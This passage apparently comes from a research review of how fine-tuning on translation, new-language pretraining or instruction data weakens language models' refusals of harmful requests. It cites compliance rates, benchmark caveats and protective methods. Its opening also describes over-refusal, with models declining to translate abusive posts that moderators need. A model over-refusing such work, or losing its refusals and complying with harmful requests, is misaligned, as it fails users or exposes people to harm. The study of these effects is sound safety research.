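It isn't obvious that a model should refuse such requests. Chu and colleagues argue that it should, and note that a professional code of ethics requires human translators to turn down material that could harm the public. But a moderator who can't read French needs a translation of an abusive message in order to remove it. Refusals can also be mistakes. *MultiSlav* (2025) describes an English sentence about an apartment exploding when an official arrived. A chat model translated it into Polish but blocked it when the target was Czech. When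 a model starts translating everything, some of the refusals it loses may be ones nobody wanted.

### The task or the French

Jan and colleagues' other training runs provide a rough check on whether French was responsible. Summarization, classification and code training teach no French, yet they also raised compliance on the French prompts in most of the open models, so a model can lose these refusals without any training in French. Gemma's compliance rose from 24% to 67% after summarization, 49% after classification and 98% after code. Phi-3 answered every translation prompt after each of the four kinds of training.

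Translation training eroded safety more than summarization or classification training in some models. Llama-3.1 answered 98% of the translation prompts after translation training, compared with 43% after summarization and 69% after classification. One would expect this from Lyu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models are least safe on inputs resembling their training data. The resemblance could lie in the instruction to translate, in the French text, or in both.

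An attempt to repair the damage suggests that the model had learned something quite narrow. Jan and colleagues repeated the training with 200 added safety examples, all written as ordinary text requests. In the Llama-3.1 copy trained on summarization, compliance with the translation prompts dropped from 43% to 2%. In the copy trained on translation, it stayed at 98%, even though the same examples cut that copy's compliance on code prompts from 26% to 2%. This copy could still learn to refuse, but the learning didn't carry over to translation requests. Its translation compliance fell to 35% only when the safety examples included harmful translation requests.

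This fits the idea that translation training teaches a model to transform whatever text it gets. Every example pairs a passage with its translation, and the right response never depends on whether the passage is pleasant. The evidence is not conclusive, because the translation prompts were also the only ones built around French text. The test did not include a direct request for hate speech written in French, which would have helped to separate the effect of the translation task from the effect of the French text.

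*Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, covers more languages. The team wanted to translate posts into English before checking them for abuse, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept refusing to translate them. They fine-tuned it on translation data and gave it toxic posts to translate from 17 languages, including German and Amharic. Refusals became less common in every language. Annotators also checked a sample of posts in Thai, German, Ukrainian, Malayalam and Arabic that an automatic detector had flagged as refused by the original model. The fine-tuned model had translated all of them. Because refusals fell in all 17 languages, the shared translation task is a more plausible explanation than any one language. The refusal comparison did not include ordinary harmful requests, so it cannot show whether the model became less safe in general.

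The narrow explanation does not fit GPT-4o-mini's results on the classification prompts, which contained no French, very well. The model's compliance with these prompts rose from 52% to 91% after translation training, but was no higher than 61% after training on any of the other three tasks. Perhaps the translation and classification formats both encourage a model to perform an operation on a text without considering its meaning, but Gemma's compliance fell from 62% to 35%. With one run per model, there is little basis for choosing an explanation.

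### Learning to translate and learning to converse

Someone who adapts a model to Hindi usually wants it to answer questions in Hindi, and translation training doesn't teach that. In Jan and colleagues' data every answer was in English, so the models practised reading French but not replying in it. The French passage also determined the content of each answer. With conversational data, the model gets many kinds of request and has to work out each answer itself and write it in the new language.

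*Do as I do (Safely)* similarly distinguishes instruction-following data from task-specific data with clear correct answers, such as multiple-choice questions, and argues that the safety risks of each need separate study. Translation is closer to the task-specific kind, even though a passage can have several good translations.

The two kinds of training could therefore weaken safety on different kinds of requests. Translation training should mainly affect requests to translate, as it did in Llama-3.1 and Gemma. Conversational training in Hindi rewards helpful answers to direct requests, and most harmful test requests are direct. Conversational training might be unsafe even if translation training in the same language were completely safe. Conversely, the 98% for Llama-3.1 is no reason to expect a comparable loss in a model that learns to chat in French.

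The design supports a ranking of four data sets, with code well ahead of the others, but it cannot isolate the effect of language because the translation run has no English control. The training data for Jan and colleagues' copies also differ in task, subject matter and probably length, since a scientific paper is much longer than a typical translation example.

A team could hold the task fixed without much difficulty by training three copies of a model to produce the same English passages, one from French, one from Hindi, and one from clumsy English paraphrases. Only the language of the input would differ. The team could then give each copy direct harmful requests in all three languages to see whether training on French or Hindi had weakened safety more than training on the English paraphrases.

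## Before-and-after tests of continued pretraining on a new language

Continued pretraining comes closer to teaching a language alone than training on translation data, which teaches a task as well as some of the language. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 trained safety-trained chat models further on text in a new language and compared their safety scores before and after. Three found losses without protective measures, and the fourth found mostly gains. The results differ largely because the studies used different tests, and only one measured refusals.

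### A billion tokens of Chinese

Li and Lee's experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat is still informative despite its age, because they trained the model on the same Chinese text in eleven ways. In the plainest version, they updated all the weights on one billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They then gave the model prompts from ToxiGen, in English and in a Chinese translation, and used a classifier to flag toxic output. Toxic output stayed close to zero on the English prompts (0.03% before training and 0.05% after) but rose from 0.22% to 5.74% on the Chinese prompts. Llama-2-7b, the base model without any safety training, reached 24.80% on the Chinese prompts, so the Chinese training closed a little over a fifth of the gap between the chat model and the base model.

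TruthfulQA scores fell more in English, from 44.6 to 40.2, than in Chinese, from 49.7 to 48.5. The base model scores 39.0 in English, so the model lost most of its gain from chat training. Lost knowledge is an unlikely cause, even though TruthfulQA is largely a test of knowledge, because the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in English, rose from 46.6 to 49.1. A partial return to the base model's behavior is a better explanation. The same may have happened in Chinese, with the model's improved Chinese masking part of the effect on its score.

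The toxicity result is harder to interpret because the training also changed the language of the model's answers. On a separate set of Chinese prompts, the starting model answered in English 99% of the time, and the trained model answered in Chinese 84% of the time. The table shows percentages for the starting model and eight of the eleven trained versions. The (IA)³ method only rescales some of the model's internal signals. The higher learning rate is ten times the lower one.

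| Training on the Chinese text | Answers in Chinese to Chinese prompts | Toxic output on Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1 | 0.22 |
| (IA)³, lower learning rate | 1 | 0.17 |
| (IA)³, higher learning rate | 4 | 0.11 |
| LoRA, lower learning rate | 29 | 0.79 |
| All weights except attention | 59 | 3.15 |
| All weights except the last ten layers | 76 | 4.69 |
| All weights | 84 | 5.74 |
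| All weights except the first ten layers | 89 | 7.12 |
| LoRA, higher learning rate | 91 | 7.97 |

Across the starting model and all eleven trained versions, the correlation between the two columns is 0.95. One explanation is that harder training erodes more safety and also teaches more Chinese. Another is that Llama 2's safety training mainly covered its English output. In that case the model's Chinese may have been toxic all along, and training merely got it to write in Chinese. The LoRA runs cannot decide between these, because raising the learning rate increased both the strength of training and the share of Chinese output. (Higher learning rates also tend to cost more safety in English fine-tuning.)

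A rough calculation suggests that the output language does not fully explain the toxicity. If all the toxic output was in Chinese, about 2.7% of the Chinese answers were toxic after the weaker LoRA run and about 8.8% after the stronger one. This assumes that the model answered in Chinese equally often on both sets of prompts.

Repetition could account for some of the remaining rise. After training all the weights, 55% of the four-token sequences in the Chinese prompts and answers were repeats, up from 10%. The figure was 24% after the weaker LoRA run and 62% after the stronger one. Many ToxiGen prompts are hateful, so a model that repeats its prompt will produce toxic text even if it is no more willing to help with harm. The classifier is also the default one for ToxiGen, an English data set, so its results on Chinese text are less certain.

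The (IA)³ runs used the same billion tokens as the others, yet the model kept answering in English and its toxicity did not rise. Exposure to Chinese text therefore isn't enough to raise toxicity. The training has to alter the model's behaviour substantially, and in this experiment every run that did so also made the model write more Chinese.

### Keeping the chat template

Continued pretraining normally uses raw text without the chat template. Chen and Lee (*InstructionCP*, 2024) tested whether leaving out the template causes some of the damage. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 chat model on 100 million tokens of Traditional Chinese, once as plain text and once with each text placed inside the template as the assistant's answer to an empty user message.

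The plain run had small effects on the safety scores. On Chinese prompts, toxicity rose from 0.14 to 0.26 and TruthfulQA fell from 52.7 to 50.5. On English prompts, toxicity rose from 0.10 to 0.12 and TruthfulQA fell from 51.6 to 50.8. Ordinary conversation got much worse. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores a model's replies out of 10, the English score fell from 7.8 to 4.3, and Chen and Lee saw answers that strayed from the question or failed to stop.

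With the template, nearly all of these losses disappeared. Toxicity was 0.16 in Chinese and 0.07 in English, TruthfulQA was slightly higher than before training in both languages, and the English MT-Bench score was 7.6. The model also answered 99% of Chinese prompts in Chinese, compared with 49% after the plain run and 9% before training.

In Li and Lee's runs, more Chinese output generally came with more toxicity, but the model that almost always answered in Chinese was less toxic than the one that did so half the time. Both runs used the same Chinese data, so the language cannot explain the gap. If the gap is real, some of the safety loss in the plain run came from the missing template.

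Chen and Lee's table doesn't give the unit for its toxicity scores, and whether the gap is real depends partly on that unit. If 0.14 and 0.26 are fractions, the plain run raised toxicity by 12 percentage points. If they are percentages, like Li and Lee's figures, the rise is about a tenth of a percentage point and means very little. The TruthfulQA differences are also only a few points, with one run of each kind. The MT-Bench result is too large to dismiss as small, but MT-Bench measures conversation quality far more than safety.

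The benefit of the template seems to conflict with Budathoki and colleagues' experiment, in which training on English instructions reduced safety more with the chat markers than without them. The empty user message may explain the difference, because it gave Chen and Lee's model no request to learn to comply with, while Budathoki's models were trained on thousands of requests followed by helpful answers. The tests also differ, since Budathoki's team measured harmful compliance.

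The choice of text also mattered. Chen and Lee tried Wikipedia articles that were hard for the model to predict and two sets of instruction data that were easy, and they report success with the easy sets. They suggest that easily predicted text disturbs the model less because it resembles the model's own output. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that a model loses little safety when it trains on its own answers. The method may therefore protect a model less well when it trains on ordinary web text, which most language adaptation relies on.

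Chen, Hwang and Lee (2025) claim in the published version of *InstructionCP* that the method preserves what the model learned from human feedback. The 2024 scores support this for conversation, but they don't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests, because neither ToxiGen nor TruthfulQA contains such requests.

### Safety scores that rise with training

The apparent gains come from ElChat, the method that Yamaguchi and colleagues developed for seven languages. Before applying any remedy, they trained the Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B chat models on 500 million tokens of each language, once with the original vocabulary and once with 10,000 added tokens. To limit the damage and the computation, they updated only the first two and last two layers and the parts that convert between tokens and the model's internal signals.

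They tested safety with translated versions of ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, a similar collection of veiled hate speech. The score is the percentage likelihood that a model favours benign sentences over harmful ones, so higher means safer. The table gives percentages averaged over the seven languages. It also includes IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions in English.

| Model and training | IFEval | ToxiGen | ImplicitHate |
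|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, starting model | 70 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5, original vocabulary | 37 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5, added tokens | 40 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5, ElChat | 54 | 16 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, starting model | 73 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1, original vocabulary | 30 | 14 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, added tokens | 34 | 20 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1, ElChat | 47 | 15 | 13 |

Taken at face value, the scores show that training on ordinary web text with the added tokens, and no safety data, doubled the models' safety and roughly halved their ability to follow instructions. ElChat then blends the trained model's weights with the starting model's and copies back the starting model's weights for the chat markers. This partly reversed both changes, recovering some instruction-following and lowering both safety scores. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain that safety fell because the starting model, which was blended back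 in, has the lowest safety scores.

A measure of safety training would be unlikely to improve as a model forgets its chat training and worsen as that training returns. Every model in the table also scores 20% or less, although a model with no preference between benign and harmful sentences should score about 50%. The scores probably depend heavily on how predictable the sentences are for reasons unrelated to harm, such as length or translation quality.

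A further test with Qwen3-14B supports this reading. Qwen3 officially covers Bengali and Telugu but not Amharic. Training with the original vocabulary raised the ToxiGen score only in Amharic, from 11% to 16%, and lowered it from 13% to 10% in Bengali and from 8% to 7% in Telugu. Adding tokens to the vocabulary raised the score to between 23% and 29% in all three languages, perhaps because a new vocabulary changes how sentences are split into tokens and therefore the probability the model assigns to each sentence.

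The TruthfulQA scores are even less stable. Llama 3.1 started at 34% in Amharic, 45% in Tamil and 30% in Sinhala. After training with the original vocabulary, it scored 0% in Amharic, 0% in Tamil and 94% in Sinhala. No plausible change in truthfulness could produce that pattern. The model may have started picking answers by a rule unrelated to their content, such as their position in the list.

These results give no reason to think that the models became safer or less safe in what they would help a user do.

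### English refusals after training on five languages

The best evidence comes from Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*. They trained two sizes of OLMo 2, an open chat model with published training data, each on 200 million tokens of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo. They measured safety with the Tülu 3 suite, a collection of English tests that mostly check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The suite also includes harmless requests that a model should answer, and its score is an average across tests, so a one-point drop isn't the same as a one-point rise in the harmful compliance rate.

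The safety score fell in all ten cases when all weights could change and no protection was used. Scores are out of 100, and higher is safer. The lower rows show results for Source-Shielded Updates, the proposed remedy.

| Model and training | Start | Nepali | Kyrgyz | Amharic | Hausa | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, unprotected | 85.1 | 77.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 | 80.7 | 81.6 |
| 13B, unprotected | 82.1 | 74.5 | 71.0 | 79.2 | 65.7 | 78.2 |
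| 7B, shielded | 85.1 | 84.2 | 84.6 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| 13B, shielded | 82.1 | 80.9 | 78.9 | 81.9 | 79.7 | 81.3 |

The unprotected 7B model lost 5.4 points on average, and the 13B model lost 8.4. All ten scores fell, by 3 to 16 points, which is hard to attribute to chance, so training on a new language clearly can weaken safety in English. Many models lose as much or more after harmless English fine-tuning, although the comparison is rough because the scales differ.

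The differences between languages are much less certain. Hausa did the most damage in the 13B model, 13.5 points more than Amharic, but slightly less than Amharic in the 7B model. In the 7B model, languages that are rarer on the web tended to cause smaller losses, with Nepali the most damaging and Igbo the least. The 13B results do not follow that order. Each score comes from one trained model and one test, and some of the variation is probably noise.

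Safety fell further with more training on the same language. The 7B model's safety score dropped 1.6 points after 20 million tokens of Igbo and 3.5 points after 200 million. A newer model, OLMo 3 7B, dropped only 0.8 points after training on Igbo. That smaller drop might reflect a sturdier model or luck, since it comes from a single run on one language.

Refusals held up better than the models' other chat abilities. On four English tests of conversation, instructions and mathematics, the unprotected 7B model lost 34% of its starting performance on average, compared with 6% on the safety suite. The true loss of safety could be larger than 6%, since a model that follows instructions less well may also be worse at carrying out harmful ones. Language mixing may also make the scores less accurate, because a judge could easily misread an answer to a harmful request that switches languages. Yamaguchi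 and colleagues found that some of the adapted 7B models switched into the new language when answering English instructions, in up to 17% of answers for one training method.

Source-Shielded Updates freezes half of the model before training starts. It runs 500 examples of the original English instruction data through the model and scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the signal it receives:

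$$s_{ij} = |\theta_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

Here θᵢⱼ is the weight and Xⱼ is its input across the examples. The method adds up the scores in each column of a weight matrix, freezes the half with the highest totals, and trains the rest on the new language. The safety score then fell by only 0.1 points on average in the 7B model and 1.6 in the 13B model. Both models learned the new languages about as well as the unprotected versions and translated from English slightly better.

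Freezing randomly chosen columns also helped considerably, limiting the average loss to 1.6 points in the 7B model and 3.8 in the 13B model. Over half of the benefit therefore came from changing fewer weights, and the rest from choosing the right ones to freeze.

### The missing English run

None of these four studies also trained the same model on an equal number of tokens of English or program code, so their results measure drift but don't show how much of it the new language caused. For OLMo 2, the missing run would use 200 million tokens of English web text, with the same learning rate and number of updates, and no chat template. If the 7B model also lost about five points in that run, its average loss across the five languages would be ordinary drift.

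A smaller loss of safety after training on English than on Igbo would be harder to interpret. OLMo 2 has already read a great deal of English web text, so more of it should change the weights less than Igbo does. Igbo might then reduce safety more because the text is unfamiliar, rather than because it is in a new language. A run on code would help, especially in a programming language the model knows poorly, because it would provide unfamiliar text without a new human language. The runs could also differ in content even with equal token counts, since 200 million tokens of Amharic may contain far less text than 200 million tokens of English.

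The extra run would have taken little additional compute. Unprotected training of the 7B model took just under ten hours, and the main comparison already included 70 adapted models. Yamaguchi and colleagues probably left it out because they wanted to compare ways of preventing forgetting, and the unprotected run is the right baseline for that.

The results separate language learning from safety loss to some extent. The shielded 7B model learned the new languages and lost almost no safety. Training the 7B model on Igbo with AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA, reduced its safety without improving its Igbo. Its translation into Igbo got slightly worse, from 23.0 to 22.3 on a 100-point scale, and its reading comprehension did not improve. Its safety score still fell by 4.6 points, compared with 3.5 for the unprotected model, which had learned a good deal of Igbo. The difference between those two losses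 is small enough to be noise.

So learning a language probably does not inevitably erode refusals, but careless training could still do more damage in a new language than in English. The damage could also be greatest on prompts in the new language. Li and Lee's model changed far more on Chinese prompts than on English ones, but the only proper test of refusals was in English. A developer who adapts a model to Hausa needs to know whether it will refuse harmful requests in Hausa, and none of the four studies measured that.

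## Before-and-after tests of instruction tuning in a new language

The most informative before-and-after test is of a model tuned in Basque and given harmful requests in both Basque and English. In *DIPLomA*, Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 261,000 Basque request-answer pairs, mixed 80:20 with English ones. The share of harmful requests that got a safe answer rose from 7% to 23% in Basque and fell from 94% to 90% in English.

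### Four models and a hundred requests

The test used 100 AdvBench requests, which a native speaker translated into Basque. People rated the Basque answers and GPT-4o rated the English ones. The team gave the same requests to two other models. The first is Llama-eus, a base model adapted to Basque, trained further on the same pairs. The second combines Llama-eus with the chat training of Llama-3.1-Instruct by adding weights together. The table gives percentages, and the columns on following instructions and correct Basque come from 100 ordinary requests.

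| Model | Follows instructions, Basque | Correct Basque | Safe answers, Basque | Follows instructions, English | Safe answers, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Instruct (starting model) | 15 | 37 | 7 | 81 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-Instruct, trained on the pairs | 45 | 58 | 23 | 77 | 90 |
| Llama-eus, trained on the pairs | 42 | 76 | 5 | 63 | 15 |
| Merged model | 69 | 79 | 55 | 76 | 94 |

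The English results are evidence against a large, inevitable loss of safety. Llama-3.1-Instruct's safety score on English requests started at 94 and fell by only 4 points, even though the training tripled its score for following Basque instructions. With 100 requests and one run, that difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so the true change could be anything from a small gain to a loss of about 11 points. Plenty of harmless English fine-tuning does more damage than that. However, AdvBench is an insensitive test, so a harder set of English requests might have shown a larger drop.

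The 16-point rise in Basque is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-4o also rated the Basque answers, and its ratings showed a similar rise, from 14% to 26%.

### A score with little room to fall

The Basque test could not have shown a large loss of safety, because the model gave safe answers to only 7% of the Basque requests before the training. Even a drop to 0% would have been hard to tell from noise with 100 requests. Yet Basque is where one would most expect a large loss, because fine-tuned models tend to be least safe on inputs that resemble their training data, and four-fifths of these data were in Basque.

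This floor effect is common in less-resourced languages. Sarasua and colleagues, using GPT-4o as the rater, found that the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B gave safe answers in Basque 1%, 4% and 20% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 21% in Welsh and 26% in Swahili. All these models scored at least 92% in English. Adding a control copy trained on English would not solve the problem. If it and the Basque-trained copy both start at 7%, neither can lose more than 7 points, so a real difference in how much damage the two kinds of training do could easily go undetected.

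A safe-answer rate of 7% also doesn't mean that the model helped with the other 93% of requests, because the rating guidelines had a third label, "unassessable", for answers too incoherent or irrelevant to judge. The starting model followed only 15% of ordinary Basque instructions, so many of its answers to harmful requests were probably unusable.

Sarasua and colleagues report only the share of safe answers, so their results don't show whether harmful answers became more or less common. Suppose 60 of the 100 answers were unusable before training and 10 were unusable after it. Harmful answers would then have risen from 33 to 67, even though safe answers rose from 7 to 23. Both can rise when a model learns to write usable Basque. The Basque result is good evidence that the model learned to give more recognisable refusals, but not that it became less likely to help with harmful requests.

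### A model with no refusals to lose

Llama-eus scored far worse after training on the same pairs, with 5% safe answers in Basque and 15% in English. Corral, Sarasua and Saralegi (2024) built Llama-eus in *Pipeline Analysis for Developing Instruct LLMs in Low-Resource Languages* by training the Llama-3.1-8B base model on about 520 million words of Basque and a smaller amount of English. Neither the base model nor Llama-eus had been through safety training.

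Sarasua and colleagues call the English score a dramatic drop from Llama-3.1-Instruct's, but Llama-eus was not built from that model and had no refusal behavior to lose.

The result shows that the training pairs teach very little refusal by themselves, so most of the refusals behind the trained Llama-3.1-Instruct's 90% English score must be left over from its original safety training. That safety training probably also explains the rise to 23% in Basque. As the model came to understand more Basque, some of the refusals it had learned in other languages started to work there.

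### Adding the chat training afterwards

The merged model learned Basque first and received its chat training second, without any further training on examples. Sarasua and colleagues subtracted the weights of the Llama-3.1 base model from those of Llama-3.1-Instruct, which leaves everything that Meta's post-training had changed, and added the difference to Llama-eus:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{Llama-eus}} + \alpha\,(W_{\text{instruct}} - W_{\text{base}})$$

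The factor α sets how much of the difference to add, and the scores in the table are for α = 1. The merged model gave safe answers to 55% of the harmful requests in Basque and 94% in English. It also wrote the best Basque of the four models.

So good Basque and the original English safety score can exist in the same set of weights. The 55% also suggests that refusals learned mainly in English carry over to Basque to a fair extent once the model understands the requests. The method worked elsewhere too. By GPT-4o's ratings, the safe-answer rate rose from 20% to 85% for Gemma-2-2B in Basque, from 21% to 86% for Llama-3.1-8B in Welsh, and from 26% to 79% in Swahili. English scores for these merged models were 95% or higher. (The Welsh and Swahili requests were machine translations, which makes those two results less certain.)

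Including some English text in the first stage seems to have been important. When the team trained the base model on Basque alone before merging, the safe-answer rate in English was 72% instead of 94%. The score for following English instructions also fell from 76% to 10%, so some of the answers not counted as safe may have been unusable rather than harmful.

Merging doesn't test what instruction tuning does to an existing chat model, but it hints at a hidden loss of safety. The merged 8B model gave 55% safe answers in Basque, and the instruction-tuned one gave 23%. The merged model's better understanding of Basque could explain the gap, since Llama-eus had been trained on far more Basque text. A smaller merged model, built from Llama-3.2-3B, makes that explanation less convincing. It followed fewer Basque instructions than the instruction-tuned 8B model (40% against 53%, as judged by GPT-4o)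 but answered more of the harmful requests safely (44% against 26%).

The instruction-tuned model may therefore have learned to comply in Basque from its many helpful Basque examples, while its improving comprehension raised the score and hid the effect. This is only a suspicion, because the two models differ in size and version as well as training. A more direct test would train the merged 8B model, whose Basque score has room to fall by 55 points, on the Basque pairs.

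### Whether the training data limited the loss

The data may have weakened safety less than typical fine-tuning data would. Llama-3 models had generated the original English pairs, so Llama-3.1-Instruct was learning from answers much like its own. Fraser and colleagues found that a model lost far less safety when it trained on answers it had written itself.

This applies best to the English fifth of the mixture, which is about 65,000 pairs if the team used all the Basque ones. Those pairs would have reinforced the way the model already answered in English, the language in which its safety held up. The Basque pairs are a looser match. Their content and layout come from the Llama family, but their wording comes from a translation system, and the starting model could hardly write Basque.

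The learning rate was also low, at 0.000007, about a third of what Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2. Sarasua and colleagues chose when to stop training by checking how well the model followed Basque instructions. The source of the data, the English share and the light training could each have protected the model's safety. They did not vary any of these factors during instruction tuning, so the separate effects are unknown.

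Safety has fallen further with other combinations of model and data. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) reports that Llama-2-7b-chat gave unsafe answers 2% of the time before LoRA training. The rate rose to 36% after training on a mixture of Chinese and English Alpaca data, 21% after a Hindi and English mixture, and 33% after English alone. *Tongue-Tied* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) reports that even harmless data in a very rare language can make a model comply with more harmful requests, but the study has no English control, so the rise could come from fine-tuning itself rather than the language.

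### A released Basque model and its parent

A second Basque project compared adapted models with the chat models they came from. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, trained the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 Instruct on 4.3 million Basque documents together with a million English instructions. Each model generated the instructions and answers it was then trained on. The training combined continued pretraining with instruction tuning, and the models in the safety test were not trained on any Basque instructions.

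Three people labelled the answers to a new set of prompts in Basque and English. The violation rate is the share of unsafe prompts that led to an unsafe answer, in percent:

| Model | Basque | English |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, parent | 8 | 4 |
| 8B, adapted from the parent | 24 | 16 |
| 8B, same training from the base model | 44 | 20 |
| 70B, parent | 20 | 8 |
| 70B, adapted from the parent | 4 | 4 |

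Adaptation appears to make the 8B model less safe and the 70B model safer, but the test is too small to support either conclusion. It has only 50 prompts, including harmless ones that a model should answer. Every rate is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that about 25 of the prompts are unsafe. If so, the 8B model went from one violation to four in English, and the 70B model went from five to one in Basque. Chance could easily produce changes of this size. The results do make a safety loss of 40 points or more look unlikely.

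The 8B parent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, avoided violations on 92% of requests in Basque here, although the same model gave safe answers to only 7% of requests in Sarasua and colleagues' test. Sainz and colleagues attribute its low violation rate to poor comprehension, which led it to produce inconsistent but harmless answers.

The two studies use different prompts, but much of the contrast probably comes from how they score useless answers. A useless answer does not count as safe under Sarasua and colleagues' guidelines, but Sainz and colleagues do not count it as a violation. The same starting model therefore looks very unsafe in the first study and very safe in the second. After adaptation, the 8B model seems to gain safety in the first and lose it in the second, although both changes could simply mean that the model has started giving real answers in Basque. Reporting refusals, harmful answers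 and unusable answers separately would avoid this problem.

### Training on refusals in many languages

*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, reports that training models to refuse harmful requests in several languages made them less safe. Such training is an obvious remedy if helpful examples can weaken refusals. The researchers collected about 28,000 harmful requests in ten languages and had OpenAI's o1-mini answer them. They then used LoRA to train three chat models on the answers, and tested the models on 3,150 other harmful requests, also in ten languages.

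The share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% in Qwen3-8B. Both increases were reliable across training seeds, but Llama-3-8B's increase from 12.5% to 13.9% was not. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 1 to 8 percentage points.

A model that sorted o1-mini's supposed refusals classed 57% as plain refusals and 33% as borderline, meaning that they discussed a sensitive subject while trying to stay harmless. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the plain refusals alone, the rate of unsafe answers fell below its starting level in Llama-3 (5.9%) and Qwen3 (4.0%). Gemma's rate improved to 12.0%, but was still more than double its original level.

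This follow-up is evidence against Zhang and colleagues' view that forgetting is the most important cause of the damage. Mathematics scores fell by about the same amount with or without the borderline answers, so both versions of the training made the models forget something. Yet in two of the three models, safety rose with one version and fell with the other. In those two, what the answers taught seems to have mattered more than forgetting. Gemma's remaining safety loss could be due to either.

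Gemma also became less safe in languages outside the training data. Six of the ten test languages, including Italian, Korean and Swahili, did not appear in training. Yet Gemma's rate of unsafe answers rose by 14 to 19 points in each of the study's three groups of non-English languages, and most of the languages in those groups were not in the training data. This looks more like a general weakening of refusals than an effect of learning any particular language. The study's main comparison does not include a copy of the model trained only on the English requests, which would have tested this.

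Changes in fluency also complicate these results. Before training, 87% of Qwen3's answers in Swahili were invalid. Training reduced that share by about 10 percentage points, and unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. In Javanese, Llama-3's invalid answers halved, but its safe answers increased. Greater fluency can therefore reveal either refusals or compliance, depending on the model.

Safety examples in a regional language can help. In *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) trained Sailor2, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on 2,014 harmful requests in Indonesian paired with safe answers from GPT-4o. They report a significant improvement in safety with little loss in its other abilities. Their test requests came from the same collection as the training requests, which makes success easier than in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the test used a separate collection.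 A developer who adds refusals to a Hindi or Basque data set should check that they are in fact refusals and test the model on harmful requests from another source.

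## The same harmless data in nine languages

Hawkins and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of whether the language of the training data matters. They fine-tuned six small chat models on the same harmless examples in English and eight other languages, then compared how often each copy complied with harmful requests. The effect of language varied by model. Training on Portuguese or Hindi made the smallest Gemma and Llama models comply with more harmful English requests than training on English did. A larger Gemma model generally complied with fewer, and a larger Llama model drifted more after English than after Hindi.

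### One data set and its translations

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 1,000 English request-answer pairs, using Dolly as a starting point, and the researchers checked by hand that none touched on safety. Gemini then translated the pairs into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. The researchers chose these languages to cover several writing systems and very different amounts of online text. The first Hindi version kept too many English words, so they told Gemini to use everyday Hindi with no Latin script. They used a simpler instruction for the other languages, and those translations may contain more leftover English.

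The six starting models were instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3 (1 and 4 billion parameters), Llama-3.2 (1 and 3 billion), and Qwen3 (0.6 and 4 billion). Hawkins and colleagues chose small models because they take little compute to fine-tune and increasingly run on phones and other devices.

Every main run used LoRA with the same learning rate and an α/r ratio of 8. The team trained each of the six models on each of the nine languages with three random seeds, for one pass over the data and separately for three, which produced 6 × 9 × 3 × 2 = 324 fine-tuned models. The full set of 357 also includes the six starting models and 27 copies trained with a gentler LoRA setting. Those 27 also drifted.

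This design meets most of the conditions for an English control, although the number of tokens still differs between languages. The team trained the models intensively to make sure that 1,000 examples would change them, so the size of the drift may not be typical of ordinary projects.

### The safety test

The harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench, which Xie and colleagues built by merging the categories of ten earlier test sets. Those sets covered fraud and sexual content heavily but had little on self-harm, and the team wrote new requests until each of the 44 topics had ten. Five topics concern hate speech and 19 concern crimes or other wrongs. Another 15 are "potentially inappropriate", such as promoting a religion, and five involve advice that might require a professional.

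Compliance varies widely between these groups. Across the 56 models that Xie and colleagues tested, average compliance was 9% to 11% on harassment, sexual crimes and crimes involving children, but 74% to 80% on legal advice and on promoting a religion or an ethical belief. The two milder groups make up 200 of the 440 requests, so a model could reach a harmful compliance rate of 45% without helping with hate or crime.

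Hawkins and colleagues translated the requests with Google Translate, because language models often refused to translate them. Native speakers reviewed all 440 requests in each language and rewrote any whose meaning had changed. Each fine-tuned copy then answered the requests in English and in its own training language, at a temperature of 0.7. NLLB-200, a translation model, translated the training-language answers into English. The small Mistral judge that Xie and colleagues had trained then labelled the answers.

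In Xie and colleagues' tests, the judge correctly classified 91% of refusals and 93% of compliant answers. If those rates hold here, the measured gap between two copies will be about 15% smaller than the true one. The judge sometimes classified answers with bulleted lists as compliant even when they didn't help with the request, and compliant answers with closing disclaimers as refusals. These errors should affect all copies in much the same way on the English test. On the training-language test, translating the answers could introduce further errors.

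### Results for the three smallest models

The table gives harmful compliance rates, in percent, after one pass over the data. Each figure after training is an average over three seeds.

| Test and training | Gemma-3-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English requests, starting model | 30.2 | 34.5 | 83.2 |
| English requests, trained on English | 65.5 | 38.4 | 69.8 |
| English requests, trained on Portuguese | 72.0 | 49.5 | 72.5 |
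| English requests, trained on Hindi | 76.8 | 50.5 | 36.5 |
| Portuguese requests, starting model | 17.7 | 13.2 | 65.7 |
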